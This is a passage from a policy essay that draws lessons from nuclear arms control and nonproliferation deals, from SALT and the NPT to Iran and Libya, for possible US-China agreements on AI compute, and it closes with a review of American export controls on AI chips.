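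The United States and China are closer to equal in AI than Washington and Moscow were in atomic weapons in 1946, which should make it easier to exchange concessions at the same time. Both have data centres to declare and models to test. But if Washington asked China to list its chips first and promised to consider easing export controls later, Chinese officials could make Wallace's objection. Exchanging lists simultaneously would avoid that objection, but it would not change the mind of a leader who had already decided, as Stalin had, to get the technology whatever he was offered.

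In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger writing as Signore Galilei suggests, as one possible lesson for AI, that partial measures may be more feasible than a single authority with a monopoly. The next successful agreements were indeed partial.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war over the next thirteen days. Diplomatic messages were dangerously slow. The Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

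The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, at first a pair of teleprinter links. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American warplanes over the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not their purpose, which a short message could explain. An AI incident would be harder to explain by hotline, because the government receiving the message might not be able to see the AI agents at all, and the government sending it might not know what they were doing.

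In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but these could look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Americans asked for about seven visits a year and Khrushchev offered no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests out. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory, for instance by collecting radioactive dust from the air.

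The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout. It did not slow the arms race much, because both superpowers moved their tests underground and conducted more after the treaty than before it.

A comparable AI deal might ban new data centres above a certain size, since satellites can find them. Companies would probably respond by training models across several smaller sites. That would be slower and more expensive, so the ban would do some good, but it would also make the training harder to find. The ban on atmospheric tests also made the air cleaner, and that benefit continued after testing moved underground. A ban on huge data centres has no equally clear benefit if the training moves elsewhere.

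A terrible shock doesn't guarantee an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even though Baruch presented it only ten months after Hiroshima. People who expect a frightening incident to produce an AI deal often have the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in mind. That crisis may have helped produce agreements because it frightened both leaders at once and neither had a nuclear monopoly to protect. The September 2026 incident channel did follow a summer in which American AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but those break-ins did not bring Trump and Xi close to war.

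### What SALT counted and what it left out

In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that ended the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later cut this to one site each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

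| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |

Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union check arms limits without admitting inspectors, because each could photograph the other's silos and submarine yards. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to photograph. The United States and China could make the same promise about large data centres, and neither would give up much by doing so.

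The arrangement caught at least one violation. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. The satellites could show that the radar existed, but the two governments argued about its purpose, and the Soviet government denied breaking the treaty until 1989. A similar dispute about AI could last longer than the race to develop it.

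The United States accepted fewer launchers partly because it was ahead in developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It deployed them in 1970, and the agreement did not limit them. The two sides had discussed a ban, but neither side's offer had much chance of acceptance. Washington's required inspectors on Soviet soil, and Moscow's would have let the Soviet Union go on testing until it caught up.

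The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them soon afterwards. Its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. By the end of the decade, it was building up a force of 308 SS-18 missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads. Together they could deliver 3,080 warheads, nearly three for every American missile silo, without exceeding the limit on launchers. American strategists worried for years that a surprise attack could destroy their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreements for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world full of MIRVs.

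A cap on chips could fail in the same way. The United States might accept a generous limit for China because American companies had better algorithms, then find that Chinese companies had learned those algorithms and could get far more from the same chips.

The history of MIRVs also suggests that some limits work only if governments agree to them early. A ban on flight tests could have worked in 1968, before either side had finished testing, because satellites and radar could have detected the tests. Once a missile had flown successfully with several warheads, satellite images could not show how many were under its nose cone. Governments may likewise be able to stop a new kind of AI before anyone has trained it, but they will struggle to find every copy afterwards.

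*Cold War to Code War*, a paper by the campaign group ControlAI, acknowledges that SALT did little to reduce arsenals but credits it with preparing the way for later treaties that did. That is partly right, since American and Soviet officials learned to negotiate about numbers and kept meeting for decades. But Soviet long-range warheads rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to about 10,000 in the late 1980s before the large cuts came. A first AI agreement that left out the most important technology could do similar harm, and the parties might not have twenty years to correct it.

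### Unequal cuts, with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more, so it destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. They finished by the middle of 1991.

The Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts because the treaty would leave both sides with none of the missiles it covered. It also wanted the United States to remove the missiles it had begun to station in Europe in 1983, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and the treaty required this. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending as well.

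The American missiles gave Washington something to trade, which lends some support to the case for racing. However, the removal of an AI model would be harder to confirm than the scrapping of a missile, because the United States could not be sure that China had deleted every copy. Researchers in both countries would also still know how to train another.

A common ceiling on AI compute would require the United States to give up more than the other side, as the Soviet Union once did. American officials would need a strong reason to accept that. Gorbachev had one because the Soviet economy was failing, but Trump has no comparable economic reason in 2026.

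Inspection under the treaty went much further than before. American inspectors spent years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors were allowed to scan what left the factory. They only needed to tell the two missiles apart, not learn how either worked. An inspector at an AI data centre has the similar task of telling training from serving customers, but a slight change in software can turn one into the other overnight.

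The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles.

### The end of New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required.

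Until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, both countries said they were still keeping to the limits. An AI limit would be unlikely to last three years in those conditions. Missiles and submarines take a long time to build, and each side could still count them by satellite, but a company could train several generations of models in those three years.

Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump did not take up the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He wanted a treaty that covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. Russia said Britain and France should then be included too.

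American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that an extension could only be formal. His view counts against relying on an unwritten understanding, such as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for anything as demanding as a limit on weapons.

Since then there have mostly been calls for talks. In September Peskov said they should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In October he called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous, according to the Vietnamese report *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026).

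Trump, Xi and Putin finally discussed the subject together in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised dialogues on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* noted that their declaration set no timetable. Xi also proposed a channel for the three countries to communicate in a crisis.

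China says the two larger nuclear powers must cut first. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A ratio based on those numbers would give China about 12% of the American total, far below the 60% that Japanese admirals found humiliating. An equal ceiling near China's present number would require the United States and Russia to scrap most of their warheads. China is likely to take the same view of any limit on compute, where it is also well behind.

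New START also shows that a deal between two countries can stop making sense when a third catches up. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but its arsenal became a serious obstacle to American-Russian arms control only in the past decade. A third country could catch up sooner in AI. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

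### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe studied nuclear weapons because rivals had seriously discussed sharing control of a powerful new technology, but they list many reasons why the comparison with AI could mislead. Perhaps the most important is that a country eventually has enough nuclear weapons. Once it can be sure of striking back after any attack, more warheads add little, so it can accept a limit without much loss. Nobody has identified a level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Each side would therefore keep giving up useful capability for as long as a limit on AI lasted, and would keep being tempted to break it.

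AI also has far more civilian uses. The Washington treaty did cover merchant ships, forbidding countries to prepare them for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. This rule was workable because cargo ships look nothing like battleships. But a data centre used to design medicines may look exactly like one used to design weapons, and the same model might be used for both.

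Governments owned the battleships and missiles they agreed to limit. Most frontier AI belongs to companies, so each government would have to pass and enforce laws before it could keep its promise. Foreign officials would then have to judge whether a breach was government policy or one company's disobedience. Company ownership would help a deal in one way, because companies tell investors and customers much more than a weapons laboratory tells anyone. But AI is less open than it was in 2021, when Zaidi and Dafoe described it as more open than nuclear technology, because the leading American companies now keep their methods secret.

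Counting AI chips is also harder than counting missiles. *An International Agreement* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it estimates DeepSeek used for its R1 model. To enforce this limit, the agreement would ban clusters of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would be looking for something far smaller and cheaper than a missile silo. The agreement would also restrict research, which is harder to observe than the testing and deployment that arms treaties have mostly limited.

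Some of the differences favour an AI deal. Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests were less completely opposed. The United States and China also still trade on a large scale, though export controls and the tariff dispute have made that look like a smaller advantage since 2021.

Existing treaties may also make deals look more effective than they are. Governments are most likely to sign when they have little to give up or can easily check each other's compliance, so successful treaties may come mostly from the easier cases. Suppose rivals with little desire to compete sign 16 agreements, and rivals with a strong desire to compete sign 4. If restraint lasts in 90% of the first group and 25% of the second, the overall success rate is 77%, which is a poor guide for two determined rivals because agreements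 between rivals like them lasted only 25% of the time.

Several of these cases fit this suspicion. Both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests when they banned such tests in 1963, and both could keep testing underground. The United States shut down its one permitted missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it, because Congress thought it was not worth the money. In 1922 Hughes agreed to do without bases that he did not expect to get.

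But governments have sometimes given up weapons they valued. The United States scrapped battleships under construction after 1922, and the Soviet Union destroyed hundreds of modern SS-20s after 1987. In both cases the government had decided that continuing the competition would take too much money or lose it too much political support at home. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has reached that point with AI yet, because American AI companies can still raise enormous sums and Beijing treats catching up as a national priority.

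## What nuclear nonproliferation bargains show

Arms control deals limit states that already have the weapons. In a nonproliferation deal, states that have a technology pay or press others not to acquire it. If the United States and China limited their own AI, they would need nonproliferation deals with other countries, because those countries could reach the frontier within a few years. China may also see an American proposal as a nonproliferation deal, since the United States would be asking it to stop before it had caught up.

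### The exchange in the 1968 treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It divides its members into two classes. Five countries count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members join as states without nuclear weapons.

| Article | Who must act | Obligation |
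|---|---|---|
| I | States with weapons | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no state without them to make them |
| II | States without weapons | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | States without weapons | Let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material |
| IV | All | Share civilian nuclear technology as fully as possible |
| V | States with weapons | Share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (now obsolete) |
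| VI | All | Negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming |

The remaining articles mostly deal with procedure, such as a review conference every five years and the right to leave the treaty on three months' notice.

The states without nuclear weapons made much more precise promises than the nuclear powers did. Inspectors can find out whether a country has diverted uranium, but Article VI, on disarmament, sets no date or number, so it is hard to tell when a nuclear power has broken it. Article IV, on sharing civilian nuclear technology, is also vague, though the preamble gives it a broad scope. In the IAEA's copy of the treaty, *INFCIRC/140* (1970), the benefits open to all members include civilian by-products of the nuclear powers' weapons work.

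Stafford and Trager cite figures showing that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Stafford and Trager credit help with civilian nuclear technology for part of the success in keeping the number low, but they note that other researchers think this help has spread weapons technology. In 1974, for example, India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

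### Collusion between Washington and Moscow

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT had to be both a bargain that benefited everyone and a cartel run by the nuclear powers, though people usually describe it as one or the other. Most states preferred a world in which few countries had the bomb, so they willingly gave it up, provided their neighbours did too. The United States and the Soviet Union coerced the few that wanted it anyway.

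Suppose the two superpowers together gain 50 units of benefit from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and lose 10 for each determined state they coerce. They would still come out ahead after coercing four states, but not forty. Offers of civilian nuclear technology and the promise of disarmament matter because they keep the number of holdouts small.

The superpowers also needed each other's cooperation. If the United States had pressed an ally to give up its bomb programme while the Soviet Union offered that ally help, Washington might have lost the ally without stopping the programme. In the 1950s each superpower still saw advantages in letting some of its friends have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became much harder to lead.

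The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes that explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow was determined to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. A Soviet diplomat said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test. Washington later set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

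Nuti's evidence casts more doubt on the account of why the collusion began than on the account of how it worked. It also suggests that the great powers enforce such rules only when nothing more urgent comes up. A similar arrangement for AI would require the United States to press Israel or Japan, and China to press its own partners, while the two compete for influence everywhere else. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that this competition is already eroding the nuclear rules.

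### The promise to disarm

States without nuclear weapons complain that they kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers did not. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is more than 80% below the peak of roughly 70,000 in the 1980s, so the complaint is partly unfair. But most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow, and no treaty now limits either country's arsenal.

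The complaining states lost their best means of pressure in 1995, when the NPT's initial 25-year term ended. Its members could have agreed to a short extension that depended on progress towards disarmament. Instead, they extended the treaty indefinitely, formally without a vote. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 conference, describes how American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to get this result.

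Since then, the review conferences have achieved less and less. The last agreed final document dates from 2010, and the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without one, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), which blames differences over disarmament. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives a more specific cause. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, but Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, also attributes the failure to Iran, and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

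Disarmament was therefore probably not why the conference failed, though by the end negotiators had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START. Yet the treaty still has 191 members, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. States can resent a two-class system for decades but stay in it as long as they would feel less safe without it.

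### Six deals with single states

The NPT sets general rules, but the United States has often had to bargain with individual governments as well.

| State | Offer or threat | What outsiders checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | Threat to the American alliance and to loans for reactors | Civilian nuclear sites | No bomb |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Threat to American support and nuclear supplies | Civilian nuclear sites, with help from an informant | No bomb, after two attempts |
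| North Korea, 1994 | Two reactors, fuel oil, better relations | A freeze at one complex | Collapse in 2002, first test in 2006 |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Money, reactor fuel, promises to respect its borders | Removal of the warheads | Full disarmament, then Russian invasions |
| Libya, 2003 | An end to sanctions and isolation | Removal of the equipment | Full disarmament, then the fall of its government |
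| Iran, 2015 | Relief from sanctions | Uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant | Compliance until after the United States left |

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, while the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 soldiers from the country. He planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that they would reconsider the whole relationship, and in 1976 he dropped the purchase. He could do this without admitting to the weapons programme, because the plant also had a civilian use. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that such ambiguity helps, because a government loses less face by returning to the rules if it can deny having broken them. A government caught training a forbidden AI model could likewise claim that the model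 was for medical use and stop training it.

Taiwan also gave in, and promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium. The United States then withdrew its recognition of Taiwan's government in 1979 and ended their defence treaty. By 1987 Taiwan was building a small plutonium facility. The Americans learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA, and forced Taiwan to shut down both the facility and its main research reactor.

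Pressure worked in both cases because the two governments depended on the United States for protection and nuclear supplies. Washington could use American chips to pressure most of its allies in the same way today, but it has no such leverage over China.

### North Korea and the cost of slow payment

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led group would provide two reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations.

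The Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks later and disliked the deal. Oil shipments often came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The deal collapsed after the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

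The freeze worked at Yongbyon, where inspectors lived nearby and North Korea extracted no plutonium for eight years. But the inspectors had no right to search the rest of the country until the promised reactors were well advanced, so delays in building them postponed the inspections that might have exposed the enrichment work. A deal that opened only China's declared data centres at first, and promised chips before wider inspections, could stall in the same way.

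### What happened to Ukraine and Libya

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used the warheads without a lot more work. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia by June 1996.

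In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to ask the UN Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia has a veto in the Council. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, which the memorandum did not require, but no troops.

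Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, two months after Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying parts for his centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Americans flew much of the equipment to Tennessee. In return, the United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full relations in 2006. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government had already called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion.

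The accusation that the deal was a trick is probably wrong, because nobody in 2003 could have foreseen the uprising, and Gaddafi was years away from a working bomb. But the case could still discourage other leaders from disarming. Eight years after the deal, the governments that had made it put another goal ahead of protecting Gaddafi, and he had no bomb to deter them.

### Iran's limits, and their collapse

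About 0.7% of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosion. Enrichment raises that share, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. The early stages take the most work. Reaching 3.67%, enough for a power station, takes more than half the effort of reaching 90%, and reaching 60% takes nearly all of it.

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years. It also cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg (measured as the gas that centrifuges use), less than a third of what it would need to make one bomb, and its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. Together these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, which was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond.

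Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants daily and also monitored uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies at every stage. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump still left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then gradually exceeded them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and by 2023 American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in under two weeks.

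In a model by the political scientists Bas and Coe, a state that has no deal with a country whose nuclear programme it fears keeps watching that programme and attacks when a bomb seems close. It sometimes attacks by mistake because it cannot see the programme clearly. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they began a war with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Katzke and Futerman fear a similar attack on an AI project, which would be even harder to judge from outside.

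The US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave their negotiators 60 days to settle the details. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Within a week the two governments were arguing about when inspectors could visit. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said visits were part of the interim deal, while an Iranian diplomat said they would come only after a final one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). The memorandum soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long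 deadlock* (2026).

The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons after further enrichment. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met. He also suspected that the inspectors' real purpose was to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal* reported in October that European diplomats call access to those sites the minimum for a breakthrough with Trump, so each side wants the other to go first, as in 1946.

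The United States has reportedly offered to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% on its own soil if Iran dilutes its more enriched uranium and readmits inspectors. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, took this from the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, which cited unnamed sources. If the report is right, the United States has returned, after two rounds of bombing, to the enrichment limit it abandoned in 2018, and it now knows far less about what Iran has. On 12 November an Iranian clerical body urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the NPT, according to The Insider's *AP: Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов*.

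### What a state asked to limit its AI would learn

A promise not to attack is worth very little when it comes from the most likely attacker, as Ukraine found. South Korea had a better assurance because thousands of American soldiers lived there and a war would have killed many of them. A state that gave up advanced AI would mainly fear cyberattacks and weapons designed with AI, which stationed troops can't guard against. It could ask for the builders' best defensive tools, running on its own computers, so it would still have some protection if the relationship broke down.

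A state studying these bargains would also learn to doubt promises that must outlast the government making them. The 2015 Iran deal ran into trouble after one American presidential election, and the Agreed Framework with North Korea after one congressional election. Suppose a state makes a sacrifice it cannot undo for 16 years in return for annual American payments, and at the end of each four-year term there is a 30% chance that the next government stops paying. The state should expect about ten years of payments, so each payment would have to be worth about 1.6 times a year's sacrifice. If the state could undo the sacrifice as soon as the payments stopped, payments slightly larger than each year's sacrifice would be enough.

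Unlike Ukraine, which could not take its warheads back, Iran could restart its centrifuges. This ability gave Iran some bargaining power after 2018, but it also frightened its enemies. Keeping the means to resume a nuclear program protects a state against broken promises only if nobody bombs the facilities. Iran's foreign minister said in November that Iran now wants guarantees that the United States is serious before it goes any further, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). It is hard to think of a guarantee that a later US president could not cancel.

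Such deals are therefore likely to require larger rewards. Bell and colleagues (2023) argued, before the latest wars, that the United States was becoming less able to make and uphold nonproliferation deals and would have to "pay more" for them. In AI deals, this favours rewards that a state can keep, such as batches of chips for its own data centres. Access to a model over the internet is a weaker reward, because the supplier can end it in seconds.

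### Where AI differs from uranium

Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and traceable, but they are less dangerous to handle and much easier to resell, so more of them go missing. A trained model has no nuclear equivalent. If a country loses control of 50 kg of bomb-grade uranium, another group may build a weapon or two, but if a company publishes a powerful model, everyone with enough chips can run it. The nuclear rules have remained in force even though nine countries have acquired the bomb, but a nonproliferation deal for AI would have to prevent the first release of such a model.

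A lasting line between permitted and forbidden technology is also harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb that worked in 1945 would still destroy a city, and making one is still difficult. AI abilities get cheaper to reproduce every year, so a fixed limit would soon apply to ordinary companies, while a limit that rose with the most advanced systems would let more and more states build systems that seem dangerous today.

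Nuclear and AI bargains differ most in what a state gives up. Most countries never wanted nuclear weapons much, and power stations do not need uranium enriched to 90%, but a country that gave up frontier AI might fear for its whole economy.

That fear would be smaller if the deal separated building models from using them. Around thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them buy their enriched fuel from others. Most countries could likewise use American or Chinese models without training their own. A power station can store a year or more of fuel, which gives its owner time to find another supplier after a dispute, but a hospital that relied on a foreign company's computers would have no such reserve. The company might also be able to read the hospital's patient records.

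### Whether two tiers could win consent

The United States and China could agree that only they would train models above a certain size, and offer everyone else access to the results. Most governments could accept this and lose little at first, because they cannot afford to train such models anyway. Many countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 likewise had no means of building the weapons they agreed not to acquire.

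A few countries would resist. France and the United Arab Emirates have spent heavily on their own models because they do not want to depend on foreign ones. India refused to sign the NPT because it thought its separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states were unfair, and it would probably make the same objection to an AI deal. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the United States and China could manage to pressure a few holdouts, but only if neither offered them a way around the rules.

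Both now do something close to that, because each wants foreign users for its own technology. A government that can download a strong Chinese model for free has little reason to promise restraint in exchange for access. So the two builders would first have to make their own deal, including on what they would publish and sell.

The terms could also avoid the NPT's weakest points. The states building frontier AI could accept obligations as exact as everyone else's, including a ceiling on capability that inspectors check in American and Chinese data centres. Other states could receive tamper-protected copies of approved models to run domestically, so that their hospitals would not lose access after a change of president in a supplier country. The arrangement could also expire after perhaps five years unless the states without frontier AI voted to renew it. This would give them the leverage that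 non-nuclear states lost in 1995, when the NPT's members extended it indefinitely.

On those terms, most states would probably agree to leave the largest training runs to others for a few years. They are much less likely to accept a permanent division, because states in the lower tier would be giving up a growing share of the world's economy while relying on the promises of two governments, one of which withdrew from its nuclear deal with Iran.

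## Acting alone: export controls, racing, sabotage and one-sided restraint

A government that doubts its rival's promises can choose policies that don't depend on them. The United States has done this since October 2022, when it stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips. It could also race for a lead too large for China to close, threaten to sabotage a Chinese project that came close to superintelligence, or hold back its own companies and hope that China follows. The United States can start any of these without China's agreement, but how well they work depends on how China responds.

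### How export controls protect a lead

A company with fewer chips has to train smaller models and serve fewer customers. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to improve its models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a lead in compute therefore turns into a lead in methods, and that this will happen faster as AI takes over more of the research.

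American policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars sales to China of chips above a set performance |
| October 2023 | The ban extends to chips bought for Chinese companies in other countries |
| April to July 2025 | Officials block the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, then agree to allow it again |
| May 2025 | Officials drop President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world |
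| January 2026 | Officials start considering sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Supplying foreign data centres that rent many advanced chips to Chinese companies requires a licence |

The 2023 rule did not say whether a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to China.

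The United States approved shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China after a meeting between Trump and Xi. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the American conditions. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did, buyers had to pass checks, and the chips had to go through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. None of these conditions required Chinese developers to make their AI safer.

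On paper, the November 2026 rule stops Chinese companies from renting large amounts of compute abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than the compute of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

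### What the controls have achieved

In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including rented and smuggled chips. Export controls only partly explain why its share is small. Chinese companies also spend less on AI, so they would have less compute than American companies even without the controls. Chan told Congress the same month that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

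Many chips have also got through. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes, including purchases by universities. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs that the developers of six leading models, from four Chinese laboratories, had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies cannot legally buy Blackwells, so they would have had to rent or smuggle them.

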